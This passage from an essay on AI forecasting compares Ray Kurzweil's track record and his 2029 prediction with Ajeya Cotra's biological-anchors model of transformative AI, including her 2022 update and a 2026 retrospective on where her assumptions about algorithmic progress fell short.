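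Luu also scored other forecasters, which allows a rough comparison with Kurzweil. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3 percent, the futurist Patrick Dixon 10 percent, and the programmer Steve Yegge, who wrote about his own industry, 50 percent. Luu admitted that he had picked the successful forecasters from memory, which biases the comparison in their favour. Still, he found that people who applied one big idea to every subject generally did badly even when the idea was right. Computing did improve exponentially, as Kurzweil expected, but he was wrong about life expectancy.

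A reader commenting on Armstrong's post in 2020 thought that Kurzweil had overestimated how much hardware and biology would change but had done much better on software. The 1999 book correctly predicted that "massively parallel neural nets" would be in wide use by 2019, but it also predicted that engineers would by then be designing neural networks with the help of brain scans, which they were not. The 2029 forecast now seems to be following the same pattern, though the comment is only one reader's impression.

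Recent Turing tests are much more direct evidence of whether the 2029 date will hold than Kurzweil's 24 percent score for 2019, and that score is not the probability that it will. His record is more useful for deciding what a success would mean, because someone who makes hundreds of dated predictions will get some right by luck. But nobody picked this one out of the list afterwards. Kurzweil bet money on it in 2002 and has kept to the same year since 1999, whereas according to Luu he repeatedly postponed his date for unlimited life expectancy.

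### A forecast with the opposite problem

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published a draft forecast of when developers could afford to train "transformative" AI, which she defined roughly as AI that could make the world economy grow ten times as fast as it does now. Like Kurzweil's forecast, hers started from the brain, but it did not require anyone to understand how the brain works.

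Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing the brain does and assumed that a transformative network would need to be about that large. She then used results from existing networks to estimate how much data it would take to train a network of that size, and from that, the total computing required. Because this might be wrong, she made several other estimates, which she called biological anchors. The most extreme counted the computing done by all animal brains over evolution. According to Epoch AI, she gave the anchors 90 percent of the weight and kept 10 percent for the possibility that they were all much too low.

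Finally, Cotra forecast how fast computing would get cheaper, how much more developers would spend on it, and how much less of it better algorithms would need. She combined these forecasts to estimate the year when someone could afford the training. Kurzweil had used the brain in the same way to forecast hardware, but he then added a decade for brain research to supply the software. Cotra replaced that decade with the cost of training, which she could quantify.

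In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) gives her 2020 estimates as about a 15 percent chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a 50 percent chance by about 2050. By 2022 she had raised the chance by 2036 to 35 percent and moved the date for a 50 percent chance up to 2040. She explains that she had lowered her bar for transformative AI. She had come to think that AI able to do most of the work of AI research would be enough, because it would quickly help build the rest. She also no longer thought the first such systems would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do.

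Even Ajeya Cotra's forecast of 2040 may be too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, argues that most of her assumptions held up well, including her forecasts of spending and chip prices. Her largest mistake was expecting algorithms to become about 30 percent more efficient each year, when the actual improvement was about 200 percent. She had based that estimate mainly on one study of image recognition, and wrote at the time that she had spent less effort on it than on any other part of the model.

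Because of that mistake and some smaller ones, her figures implied that the effective computing available for training would grow 3.6-fold each year, but it grew 10.7-fold. A trillionfold increase would take about 22 years at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one. When the analyst John Crox put the newer figures into a later version of the model, it gave a date of 2030. That date is also in the future, so the correction has not yet proved right.

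Using the brain only as a measure has its own risks. In 2022 researchers found that training data should grow in proportion to a network's size, whereas Cotra had assumed that a network ten times as large needed only about six times as much data. Developers could use the finding to train better models for the same money, but it made the date in her model later because she had fixed the network's size by comparison with the brain. Readers of her update were right to find this odd, because the brain's size is a poor guide to the cost if a much smaller network can do the same work.

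Cotra described the route well but probably put the date too late. Kurzweil was mostly wrong about the route but may have the right date, so his forecast could easily turn out to be the more accurate one. Hers is easier to learn from because she wrote down a number for each step, and other people could find the wrong one, replace it and calculate a new date. Kurzweil's decade for software had no such numbers behind it, so nobody can correct it in the same way.
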